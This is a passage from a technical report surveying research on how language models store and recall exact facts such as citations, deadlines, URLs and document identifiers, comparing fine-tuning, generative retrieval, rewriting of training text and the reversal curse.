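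Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its details appeared in the model's training data. Among the 68 partly wrong citations, titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers remained unreliable even for the best-known papers. This pattern suggests that the model learned the details in that order, although Niimi did not observe GPT-4.1 during training.

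The likely reason is that blog posts and lectures mention a paper's title and first author, while page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. Similarly, a conference's name appears in thousands of places, but this year's deadline appears in only a few. Each detail has to appear often enough in the training data for the model to learn it, so a model can describe the conference fluently and still get the deadline wrong.

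Even heavy repetition may not be enough for a model to get exact details right. Niimi reports that citations come out nearly word for word once a paper has been cited about 1,250 times. But that threshold is based on a similarity score, and one citation with invented co-authors, journal and page numbers still scored 0.80 out of 1. All four errors that Niimi prints in detail involve papers with more citations than the threshold. In one of them, GPT-4.1 seems to have blended two papers by the same lead author, from 2014 and 2020, whose titles are almost identical. A model could easily mix up the details of a yearly conference in the same way, because its announcement is nearly the same every spring.

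The result for years is the weakest, though it looks the most striking. Better-cited papers were no more likely to have the right year (correlation 0.04), and Niimi concludes that the model mostly picks a plausible year for the topic. However, the prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a template with the year 2023, and all four errors printed in the paper give 2023. The analysis also leaves out the 15 fully correct citations, which by definition have the right year and include some of the most cited papers.

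Preprints and proceedings also complicate the scoring. A paper often appears online one year and in a journal or conference proceedings the next. Niimi allowed both kinds of publication but required the year to match exactly, so some of the "wrong" years may belong to another version of the same paper. In one of the four printed errors, Niimi lists the article under 2021, when it appeared online, but the journal issue came out in January 2023, the year GPT-4.1 gave. The model also got the journal and authors wrong, so it may have matched the year by luck. The other three papers had appeared by 2022, so a preprint date cannot explain why GPT-4.1 dated them to 2023. Different versions inflate the errors on years by some unknown amount, but in these examples the prompt is the likelier cause. The results for volumes and page numbers are more convincing, because the prompt was less likely to steer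 the model towards a particular wrong answer.

### Errors at the first token

When a model gives a wrong answer, the error often starts at the first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues asked 16 open-weight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with the first token of the correct answer supplied. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. In the model they examined most closely, uncertainty was highest at the first token and dropped sharply after it.

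A correct first token can also act as a hint, since someone who knows that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having known it. To separate guessing from recall, the researchers gave four models either the correct first token or a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and had been about equally probable. The models were more confident when continuing from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Some of these errors are therefore failures to recall a stored answer, which matter especially when a user words a question differently from the training data.

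This preference for the correct start was weakest for dates. In a version of the test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, confidence was higher for the correct tokens in 64.2% of pairs of questions about dates and 80.9% of pairs about the titles of works. The model may have stored dates less firmly, or the first piece of a title may narrow down the rest more than the first piece of a date does.

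The first token of a deadline may not be the hardest to get right. "2027-03-26" starts with the same tokens as every other deadline that year, so the hard choice comes at the day, whereas "26 March" starts with the day. Sok and colleagues tested facts from pretraining, so their results do not show where a fine-tuned model would go wrong. Their method also does not offer a fix, because supplying the right first token requires knowing the answer. The model's confidence is not a reliable way to choose that token. When Llama started with the wrong character, it was more confident continuing from the right character than from its own choice only 40% of the time.

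### Names, phrases and numbers

In another October 2026 experiment, Piao, Ryu and colleagues (*Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization*) stored 32 facts from conversations in each of five models. They directly calculated a change to the weights of one layer instead of fine-tuning. The models later recalled 81.1% of proper nouns but only 36.9% of descriptive phrases, such as "a lighter shade of gray".

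Much of the gap between names and phrases probably arose before the method stored anything in the weights. The method first has to choose which words in a message to store, and 44 of the 59 failures came from missing the right words or choosing the wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the correct words to store, the models recalled 91% of the facts on average. A developer who fine-tunes a model on "When are submissions due?" and "26 March" has already chosen the words, so the gap should be smaller.

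Piao and colleagues removed every question with a numeric answer before the test, so the comparison does not cover dates. They mention, without giving figures, that the method rarely selected dates or counts for storage and that the numbers it recovered were seldom exactly right.

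## Learning URLs and other identifiers by training

A web address usually mixes words that a model can often guess with numbers or codes that it can't.

### How a model builds an address that doesn't exist

Suppose last year's instructions for authors were at `conference.example/2026/authors/instructions`, and this year's, after the site was rebuilt, are at `conference.example/p/8841-author-guide`. A model that has half-learned the new address may write `conference.example/2027/authors/instructions`. No page has ever had that address, but every part of it is plausible because the domain hasn't changed, the old site put the year next, and the address had ended in `authors/instructions` for a decade before the rebuild.

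| Part of the new address | How a model can get it right |
|---|---|
| `conference.example` | From pretraining, if the conference has used the domain for years |
| `/p/` | Only by training on the new address |
| `8841` | Only by training on the new address |
| `author-guide` | Partly by guessing, but several other phrases fit as well |

The readable words are only partly predictable, because "for-authors" and "submission-guidelines" would suit the page as well as "author-guide". If eight names are equally plausible and the model has to guess the four-digit number at random, its chance of getting both right is one in 80,000.

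The error starts right after the domain, where the model chooses between "/p/" and "/2027/". Training on last year's address makes the year more likely, and once the model has written it, the rest of the old pattern becomes very likely. Many news sites put the publication date in the address, so a model that gets the date wrong by a day also gets the link wrong. Video links contain a random code, which the model has no way to work out from a pattern.

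The best current models often name the right site but the wrong page. *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on real searches from September 2026, such as "nyt connections", for which at least half of all clicks went to a single page. The models had to name that page from memory. GPT-6 Astra put the exact page first for 37.5% of this traffic and Claude Opus 5.5 for 36.8%, while both found the right site for about 52%. When the site was right, the page was still wrong about three times in ten. These figures give more weight to popular searches. On searches that were new that month, GPT-6 Astra's score for the exact page was only 8.4%.

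An earlier result looks much better, but it comes from an easier task. In *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed models a few questions paired with URLs, then had them write URLs for new questions. Nearly 90% of the corresponding documents contained the answer. The task was easier because many pages can answer a trivia question, whereas an author with a paper to submit needs one particular page.

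### Login addresses for 50 brands

Models can get even the domain wrong. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft asked models of the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. A typical prompt said that the user had lost a bookmark. The models gave 131 different hostnames (full site names, such as `login.brand.example`) on 97 domains (the registered part, such as `brand.example`).

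Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (July 2025) reported that 34% of the 131 hostnames belonged to someone other than the brand. Netcraft's summary also describes the result that way, but its breakdown counts 97 domains instead of hostnames. The brands owned 64 of them, unrelated businesses owned 5, and the other 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. The 34% is therefore 33 of the 97 domains.

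Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing, asked over several rounds and counted each domain once, so a correct domain that came up fifty times weighs the same as a wrong one that came up once. The share of wrong answers could be well below 34%, or above it, so the count doesn't support Netcraft's further conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own.

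Netcraft doesn't say whether the models could search the web. The 28 dead domains suggest that they mostly answered from memory, since a search engine is unlikely to return an unregistered domain. The best-known example in the report, a fake Wells Fargo page, was not part of the test and came from Perplexity, which does search the web. Netcraft also found that the models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global brands, and attributes this to their rarity in training data. Models would do worse on a small conference for the same reason, and anyone can register a domain that a model invents.

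### Training a model to return a document's identifier

None of these models had trained specifically to produce addresses. The most direct test of whether such training works comes from research on search engines. Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*, tried to replace the whole index of a search engine with the weights of one model. Their Differentiable Search Index, or DSI, works as follows:

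1. Every document, here a Wikipedia article, gets an identifier.
2. In "indexing" examples, the model reads the first 32 tokens of an article and learns to output its identifier.
3. In "retrieval" examples, it reads a question and learns to output the identifier of the article that answers it.
4. Training mixes the two kinds, with about 32 indexing examples for each retrieval example. Doing all the indexing first gave mediocre results.
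5. At test time the model reads a new question and writes an identifier, with no documents to consult.

They compared three kinds of identifier. An atomic identifier is a single new token added to the vocabulary for one article. A naive string is an arbitrary number that the model writes digit by digit. A semantic string is also written digit by digit, but its digits reflect the article's subject. A program sorts the articles into ten groups by subject, then repeatedly splits each group into ten until no group has more than 100 articles. The digits record which group the article fell into at each split, so articles on similar subjects start with the same digits.

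The table gives the share of new questions for which the largest model, with 11 billion weights, ranked the right article first. The last row is for an ordinary embedding search with a model of the same size.

| Identifier | 10,000 articles | 86,000 articles | 228,000 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 39.4% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Naive string | 46.7% | 27.5% | 23.8% |
| Semantic string | 48.5% | 26.9% | 40.4% |
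| Embedding search | 22.1% | 24.1% | 24.3% |

Arbitrary numbers became much harder to learn as the collection grew, and meaningful digits held up best in the largest one. The recovery from 26.9% to 40.4% is odd, but it may have to do with the data, since the largest collection had more training questions per article and different test questions.

The main difficulty was linking questions to identifiers, rather than storing the identifiers. The semantic-string model produced the right identifier 92% of the time when given the opening of an article, but 40.4% of the time when given a question about the article.

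The 40.4% also overstates the model's typical score, because Tay and colleagues reported the saved version that scored best. The model forgot articles while it trained on others and relearned them on the next pass, so its score rose and fell during training. In an appendix they give the score at the worst point of the cycle, 12.2%, and the average of the best and worst scores, 26.3%. That average is still slightly better than embedding search, but anyone who stops training at an arbitrary point should expect a score somewhere between 12.2% and 40.4%.

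### Adding new documents

Adding a page to an ordinary search index leaves the other entries alone. Mehta, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *DSI++*, checked whether the same is true of a DSI. They trained a small model on 50,000 Wikipedia articles with atomic identifiers, then continued with 10,000 new ones. Here is how often the right article came first for questions about each group:

| Further training | Old articles | New articles |
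|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | – |
| New articles only | 19.2% | 31.7% |
| Old and new articles | 28.9% | 34.0% |
| Old and new articles, plus generated questions about both | 18.4% | 48.5% |
| Old and new articles, changing only the identifiers' own weights | 32.7% | 10.8% |
| Starting again from scratch with all articles | 35.9% | 32.9% |

Training on the new articles alone nearly halved accuracy on the old ones. Training on the old articles again recovered some of the loss, though that result varied a lot between runs. Freezing most of the model protected accuracy on the old articles but left the model poor at finding the new ones.

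Mehta and colleagues' main remedy was a second model that generates questions about both old and new articles, so that the first model keeps training on both. After one update this helped only with the new articles, but after five updates in a row it beat plain retraining on old and new articles on average. It also took about a sixth as many training steps as starting from scratch each time.

Their other remedy changes how each training step adjusts the weights, favouring solutions that later small changes are less likely to upset. Without it, the model lost about 88% of the first 50,000 articles at least once during the initial training. The remedy raised the share that the model never lost by 12 percentage points. The results in the table already include this remedy, so it didn't prevent the drop to 19.2%.

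All the new articles were about new subjects. Mehta and colleagues warn that the model becomes unpredictable when a new document changes an old one, as is the case for the conference.

### Millions of passages

Pradeep, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Generative Retrieval Scale to Millions of Passages?*, tested the method on up to 8.8 million short passages. They scored each question 1 if the right passage came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on down to 1/10, then averaged the scores and multiplied by 100. The best score for their smallest type of model was 80.3 with 100,000 passages, 55.8 with a million and 24.2 with 8.8 million. Part of this drop occurs because a larger collection contains more passages that nearly fit. The score for embedding search also fell, but less, from 83.2 to 34.8.

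A bigger model didn't solve the problem. When identifiers were written as ordinary numbers, a model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 26.7 on the full collection, and one with 11 billion scored 24.3. This suggests that limited capacity wasn't the cause, though the larger model might have done better with different training settings.

Generated questions made the most difference to the results. Only 5.8% of the passages in the full collection came with a real question, so the researchers had another model write 40 for each passage. Training on these generated questions alone gave the best results. A model trained only on a page's text does badly at giving that page's identifier in answer to a question, and no version trained without the generated questions scored above 7.5.

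Mehta and colleagues trained a model on 8 million passages and then added about 842,000 more. The share of questions about the old passages for which the model ranked the right passage first fell from 16.3% to 0.1%. When they also trained it on generated questions, the share fell to 7.3%, less than half its original level.

### Two hundred million web pages

Xu and colleagues, who work for the search company Octen, have since made the method work on real web pages. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to find any of 201 million URLs. It put the right page first for 59.6% of the traffic, compared with 37.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the same traffic. The comparison somewhat favours Octen's model, which had trained on a record of which pages people clicked.

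Each URL has a code of two new tokens, and similar pages tend to share the first. When a search comes in, the model produces a code instead of the URL itself, and the program looks up the URL in a table. The program allows only codes in the table, so the model can't invent a URL or get a character wrong, though it can still choose the wrong page.

That makes the system partly a lookup. If the conference moves its instructions page, somebody could presumably correct the URL in the table without retraining the model, as long as the model already gives the right code. The 59.6% is good evidence that a model can learn which page people want, but it doesn't show whether the model could write out the URL itself.

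The overall figure hides large differences between kinds of search:

| Kind of search | Right page first |
|---|---|
| In the training data, with the same page as target | 88.2% |
| New wording, page with 11 or more training examples | 30.9% |
| New wording, page with 1 to 10 training examples | 14.3% |
| In the training data, but people now want another page | 9.5% |

A plain list of past clicks did better on the first kind, at 93.4%. The case in the last row is the most like a moved deadline. The training data ended in August and the test used September's clicks, so the model could not have learned the change. For nearly half of this traffic, the new target wasn't among the 201 million pages.

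Capacity doesn't seem to limit the model. Xu and colleagues estimate that it stores 0.66 bits per weight, well below the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. In their separate experiment on 32 million URLs, a model with 0.6 billion weights that saw each pair of search and page 16 times got 67.4% of the pairs right, slightly more than a model with 14 billion weights that saw each pair twice.

But the extra repetition lowered the small model's accuracy on searches it hadn't seen from 17.9% to 14.5%. On a smaller set of well-known pages, using 16 different searches for a page once each gave 30.6% accuracy, compared with 18.6% for two searches used eight times each.

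The timing of an exposure matters too. Xu and colleagues found that forgetting depends on the sum of the learning rates over all later training steps:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \eta_s$$

Here $t$ is the step at which the model last saw the pair, $T$ is the final step, and $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at step $s$. Pairs generally stayed among the model's top ten answers up to a $\Lambda$ of about 0.29. The model had lost half of them by 0.42 and nearly all above 0.56. At the peak learning rate of 0.0001, those values correspond to 2,900, 4,200 and 5,600 steps. Xu and colleagues therefore scheduled the most important pairs near the end of training, when the learning rate is falling. Not every fact can come last, though, and the model starts forgetting again with each new round of training.

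### Naming a source from memory

Researchers have also trained models to answer a question and name its source document without looking anything up, whereas a search model only has to return the identifier. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) did this by attaching an identifier to each training document, and the method worked on artificial biographies.

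Citing real documents proved harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put each document's title at the end of its text and continued pretraining a model on a mixture of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents. They then taught the model the format for citing titles in its answers. With a model of 7 billion weights, only 2.4% of the citations were correct, both for questions about the scientific papers and for questions about the fictional documents.

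More passes over the same text didn't help the model name a document's title from only the question and its own answer. In a test on the fictional documents alone, the share of titles it could name this way fell from 7.8% to 6.0%, although repetition raised the share it could name after reading the whole document from 27.0% to 74.6%.

Rewriting the documents did help. Huang and colleagues had other models turn them into questions and answers. Some questions gave a document's title and asked about its contents, and some answers combined facts from several documents and cited each one. This made the training text about eight times as long and raised the share of correct citations to 32.6% for the scientific papers and 24.4% for the fictional documents. A different model, with 8 billion weights, reached 39.3% and 36.2%, so most of its citations were still wrong.

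As in Octen's system, the program let the model write only titles that exist, so in these errors the model cited real documents for the wrong facts. Huang and colleagues could not restrict GPT-4.1 in this way. It got 23% of its citations right on questions about Wikipedia, where the title is often the name of the subject, and none right on questions about the scientific papers.

Titles were also much easier to learn than codes. In a preliminary experiment, Huang and colleagues gave a model of about a billion weights the text of a scientific paper and had it rank the possible identifiers. After training, it ranked the right title first 53.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% for number codes that grouped similar papers together. Without any training on the papers, it ranked the right title first 9.7% of the time, because a paper's text gives clues to its title.

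That 2.0% is far below the 92% that Tay and colleagues got with similar codes, probably because Huang and colleagues' model had much less training on the code itself. Tay and colleagues trained for up to a million steps of 128 examples, enough for several hundred exposures per article, and only the code counted towards the loss. In Huang and colleagues' method, the code is a few tokens at the end of a paper that averages 5,000 tokens, and their main experiments made only three passes over the papers.

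### An assistant for a dental faculty

In *Fine-tuning vs. RAG*, the systems administrator Michael Limberger describes a University of Toronto project to build a tool that would let staff at the Faculty of Dentistry ask questions about 94 policy documents. He began by fine-tuning a model that could run locally.

*Six Failed Runs*, from the University of Toronto Faculty of Dentistry, describes the attempts. The fourth used 164 carefully chosen question-answer pairs, with about 15 exposures per fact. The assistant did well on the practice questions but made up form names and email addresses when real users tried it. One email address combined an imitation of a Toronto web address with McMaster University's domain. Both parts look like something the model could have learned in pretraining, as do the parts of the invented conference address.

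The sixth attempt used 2,198 pairs and longer training. The model scored ten out of ten on the practice questions, then cited documents that don't exist and attached the wrong content to real document numbers. It also refused to answer some questions it had trained on.

The faculty's page concludes that fine-tuning "teaches style, not knowledge". A simpler explanation for the fourth attempt's result is that fifteen exposures are few for learning an exact value, as the staff-record experiment showed. The sixth attempt is harder to discount, but the project doesn't report its exposure count.

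This is one administrator's proof of concept, and the page doesn't include the number of questions users asked or the number of wrong answers. Its claim that accuracy "jumped from 50.4% to 87.5%" after Limberger switched to retrieval uses the same two figures that appear earlier on the page as the results of a Microsoft study. Nothing suggests that the faculty measured them on its own assistant.

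## Recalling a trained fact when the question is worded differently

The dental faculty's assistant got a perfect score on the practice questions, but this showed only that it could repeat its training examples. Answering a new question about the same fact is harder.

### Repeating and answering in FineTuneBench

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) trained five models on question-answer pairs, using the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold at the time. They checked whether each model could repeat the answers, then asked changed versions of the same questions. Newer models have long since replaced all five, so the results are dated, but few other tests distinguish as clearly between repeating a trained answer and answering a changed question.

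The researchers used four sets of facts. Two were new to the models: news from September 2024, and the weight, height, age, job, favourite colour and city of 25 invented people. The other two replaced facts the models already held: medical guidelines that had recently changed, and functions in the programming library scikit-learn, which the researchers gave invented new names. They trained the models on 150 pairs about the people and 50 from each of the other sets, with up to 30 passes over the new facts and 20 over the replacements.

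These are the percentages of correct answers for the three OpenAI models:

| Questions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, as trained | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| People, as trained | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| People, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 |
| Guidelines, as trained | 96 | 60 | 72 |
| Guidelines, as a patient's case | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Code, as trained | 100 | 100 | 94 |
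| Code, as a line to write | 18 | 6 | 6 |

Averaged over all five models, accuracy on the changed questions was 37% for new facts and 19% for updated ones. Two Gemini models that learned almost nothing pull both averages down. Even on the questions as trained, they got at most 6% of the new facts right and mostly replied that they knew of no such person. For the OpenAI models alone, the averages are about 60% and 25%.

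GPT-4o mini lost almost nothing when the news questions changed, while the larger GPT-4o lost nearly half, so fine-tuning does not always cause a big drop. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models memorise more easily. OpenAI's default settings, of which they changed only the number of passes, may also have suited the smaller model better.

Some of the errors look like the near misses that half-learned dates produce. From one news question, GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the first pitch of a baseball game was 103 degrees, but it answered 93 when the question was reworded. In the code set, it learned that `chi2` was now called `chi_squared`, but then wrote code that used `chi2_stat`, which is neither the old name nor the new one. A moved web page is more like this renamed function than like a changed guideline, because the model has to produce a new string that it could not have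 worked out.

For the news questions, however, Wu and colleagues changed more than the wording. They also replaced the general instructions before each question and removed the question's formatting. In their printed example about an invented person, the "reworded" question is identical to the training question, yet the model answered 126 pounds instead of 189. That may be a misprint. If it isn't, changing the surrounding text was enough to make the model answer incorrectly.

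The models did much worse when they had to use a fact instead of stating it. Wu and colleagues asked yes/no questions such as whether a person weighed over 150 pounds, which is like asking whether 20 March is too late. After training, GPT-4o mini got 45% of them right, up from 38%, although it could state 89% of the underlying facts when the question was reworded. None of the models got more than 61%, and guessing would get about half right. On questions that compared two people, the best score after training was 39%.

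More training helped somewhat. The OpenAI models could repeat the question-answer pairs after 10 to 20 passes, but their accuracy on changed questions kept rising until 30 passes. A developer who stops once the model can repeat its examples is probably stopping too early. Wu and colleagues also tried training on sentences with the answer blanked out and on plain statements of the fact, but both worked less well than question-answer pairs.

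### When only the year changes

Wu and colleagues also kept the wording of the news questions but changed the year. A model that had learned the temperature at the game on 8 September 2024 gave the same answer, 103 degrees, when asked about 8 September 2030. Models should decline such questions because nobody can know the answer, but the OpenAI models declined only 4% to 10% of them.

This is a serious problem for a yearly conference, because people ask the same question every year with only the year changed. A model trained on the 2027 deadline of 26 March may well give the same date for 2028.

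The training data probably encouraged the error. Only one of the 50 news pairs is likely to have mentioned a first pitch, so the model could learn to produce "103" from those words alone and ignore the year. A training set that gave the deadlines for 2025, 2026 and 2027 would force the model to use the year to tell the three answers apart. The news pairs also contained no examples of declining to answer, and the instructions required a word or a short phrase. The test therefore shows the effect of this kind of training data, and better data might do less damage.

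### From the date back to the conference

A model that has learned the date of a conference's deadline may still be unable to answer "Which conference has a deadline on 26 March?" Likewise, a model that gives the right address for the instructions page may be unable to identify the page from `/p/8841-author-guide`.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave this failure its name. They invented people and descriptions, such as a composer and the title of a work, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order. They then used prompts that were not in the training data and counted only exact matches:

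| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Given a description and asked for the name, the reverse of the order in training, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training data. Berglund and colleagues found no improvement when they tried other model sizes and families, question-answer pairs, or a training set of 40,000 examples instead of 3,000. Adding facts about other people in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements work both ways, didn't help either.

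The cause lies in what training adjusts. An example that says "The conference closes on 26 March" makes the date more likely after the name. In probability theory, that also settles the reverse, through Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{conference} \mid \text{date}) = \frac{p(\text{date} \mid \text{conference})\; p(\text{conference})}{p(\text{date})}$$

But a language model doesn't apply this rule to its own weights. It computes each probability from the tokens before it, and nothing in the training step keeps the two probabilities consistent. If the sentence is in the prompt, the same model can usually reverse it.

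In the same experiment, a model trained on many wordings of each fact gave exact answers to 96.7% of prompts it had not seen. That is close to the accuracy a deadline requires, though the answers were names and there were only 30 of them.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but named the celebrity from the parent only 33%. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have declined to answer some questions about private people.

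Anyone who writes their own training data can include each fact in both orders, though Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this takes extra capacity and exposures. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, automated the idea by training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order. They kept each name in its normal order, and a web address would need the same treatment. With the same amount of computation, their models did far better on reversed questions than models trained the usual way.

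Another approach is to change the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which is trained to fill gaps in text. On one test of reversed facts, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with a method called BICO raised its score by about 70 points.

### Stored but not recalled

Large models also fail to recall facts they learned in pretraining. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether wrong answers come from missing facts or failed recall.

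In the test for whether a model had stored a fact, the model saw the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and had to continue it or answer a question about the missing part. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either prompt were right. The recall test used four questions without the passage, each worded differently. Two asked for the fact in its original direction and two in reverse, and a model had to pass all four.

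GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. When the models could write out their reasoning first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed. They still could not recall about 11% to 12% of all the facts.

The 25% to 33% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because missing any one of the four questions counts as a failure. GPT-5 recalled about 83% of its stored facts when the questions kept the original direction and 74% when they reversed it. The storage figure may be slightly too high, since a hundred words of context can help a model guess, although the researchers tried to remove easily guessed answers.

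Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, almost as many as from the most-visited ones (99.5%). But it could directly recall only 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited. A small conference's deadline would be at least as rare as the facts from the least-visited pages.

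Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's text with natural rewordings and, surprisingly, found no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. The models had learned the facts very differently from those in *FineTuneBench*, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Pretraining data usually states a Wikipedia fact in many places and forms, whereas Wu and colleagues trained the *FineTuneBench* models on one question per fact. Rewording is probably a problem mainly when the model has seen a fact in only one form, and a developer can add other forms to the training data.

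The models recognised answers to reversed questions that they couldn't produce. When they could choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the link between the two parts of a fact exists in both directions in these models, and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall it. That may not hold for fine-tuned facts, because Berglund and colleagues found no trace of the reverse link in GPT-3's probabilities.

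Reasoning seems to help models recall stored facts rather than derive them from other facts. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models had not stored. It also cut GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2. Developers can use it without retraining, though each answer takes longer and costs more.

However, Calderon and colleagues chose facts that don't change, and all of them came from pretraining. Their results don't show how well a model recalls something it learned in a short round of fine-tuning, or whether reasoning would lead it to this year's deadline or last year's. For a developer fine-tuning a small model, storage is still a problem as well as recall. Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion version failed to store 23%.

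### Training on many versions of a fact

If a model has seen a conference's deadline only after the question "When are submissions due?", it may link the date to those words. If it has seen the date after a hundred different sentences that share only the conference's name, the name becomes the most useful thing to link it to. The usual remedy for poor recall is therefore to have a language model rewrite the source text many times, then fine-tune on the rewrites. Ovadia and colleagues tried this with a few paraphrases in 2023, and later researchers have used far more text.

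*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of rewriting. In the paper's own method, Active Reading, a model reads a document and proposes ways of studying it, such as putting the events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a known one. It then writes a new text for each proposal. In one version, the model is also told what kind of test is coming.

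Researchers trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 4 billion words for each method. The first test used obscure trivia questions based on Wikipedia, and the second used questions about companies' financial filings.

| Training text | Trivia | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
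| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, with the type of test known | 66.3% | 61.5% |

Repeating the original text was by far the least effective use of training. Lin and colleagues found that adding more paraphrases soon stopped helping, probably because there are only so many ways to reword a document. The gains from generated questions levelled off later, and Active Reading was still improving results at 4 billion words.

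On the trivia questions, the untrained model scored 65.9% when given the right document in its prompt, and Active Reading did as well. But the untrained model was poor at using documents. A larger Llama model trained to follow instructions scored 90.6% with the same documents in its prompt.

The gains also depended on how much else the model was learning. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training data, accuracy on the original trivia questions fell substantially. They recovered it by making the learning rate 30 times higher and mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining text, which made the process look more like a second pretraining than fine-tuning.

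Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, report the best score of any of these methods, using a simpler procedure. They wrote seven fixed prompts that ask a model to rewrite a passage as, for example, a list of key concepts, a case study, a teacher's explanation or a discussion between two readers. They applied these prompts repeatedly to 200 short Wikipedia passages and trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on the output. Without the passages in its prompt, the trained model correctly answered 91.3% of 974 questions about them. Before this training, the model scored 91.4% with the passages in its prompt.

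This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can enable a model to use facts to answer new questions. But it took 3,200 rewrites of each passage, or 120 million tokens in all, 4,000 times the length of the original text. An average passage of 150 tokens, about as long as a conference announcement, became 600,000 tokens of training text. With 22 million tokens the score was 87.7%, so gaining the last few points took more than five times as much text.

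With that much text, the type of rewriting mattered much less than it had for Lin and colleagues. Plain rephrasing reached 86.9%, generated questions 89.6% and Active Reading 90.3%. The number of exposures may explain much of this. Even if only a fraction of the rewrites mention a given fact, the model sees it far more than 48 times, the number of exposures after which eight-digit secrets were still only partly learned.

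When the organisers move a deadline, all this study material goes out of date at once. Tang and colleagues say they have not tested rapidly changing knowledge.

Smaller amounts of generated text can still help if they cover the right facts. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, combined plain documents with a modest number of generated questions, amounting to half as many words as the documents. They trained a LoRA adapter on the base version of a model, the one that has not yet learned to follow instructions, and then added it to the finished chat version:

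$$\theta^* = \theta_I + \alpha\,\Delta\theta_B$$

Here $\theta_I$ is the chat model's weights, $\Delta\theta_B$ is the adapter's changes, and $\alpha$ is a number up to 1 that sets the strength of those changes. The aim is to add knowledge without harming the chat model's other abilities. With no documents in the prompt, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 73.8% on an IBM technical manual and from 17.6% to 25.8% on a set of long articles.

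In a further experiment, Bhushan and colleagues generated questions only from the manual's first three chapters. Compared with training on the text alone, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on those chapters but by only 2.7 on the other two. This suggests that the benefit hardly spreads to material without questions, although they present it as a sign that it does. A developer who wants a model to recall a particular date should therefore include questions about it.

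They also found that an uneven set of questions can lead a model to give wrong answers. For an article about the risks of AI, the generator wrote several questions about a short-term risk and one about a long-term risk. Models trained with two older methods that rely heavily on generated questions then tended to answer questions about long-term risks with the short-term one. Similarly, a set with many questions about the main deadline and few about the deadline for abstracts could lead a model to give the main deadline for both.

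AI systems can now design this training data. In *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had a day and one graphics processor to teach later facts to a model trained only on text from before 1931. The best agent, using Kimi-3, raised the model's average score from 39.1% to 60.6%, compared with 48.4% for data chosen by human-written rules. In one run, it replaced up to ten questions per source with five selected questions and their paraphrases, and the score rose from 58.9% to 61.5%. The test was multiple choice, so it did not measure exact recall.

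### Rewarding correct answers

A developer can reward the model for answering varied questions correctly instead of supplying more text. But when a fact is new, as with the eight-digit secrets, the model produces no correct answers to reward. Hou, An and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *From Memorization to Absorption* by adding the correct answer to the model's own attempts.

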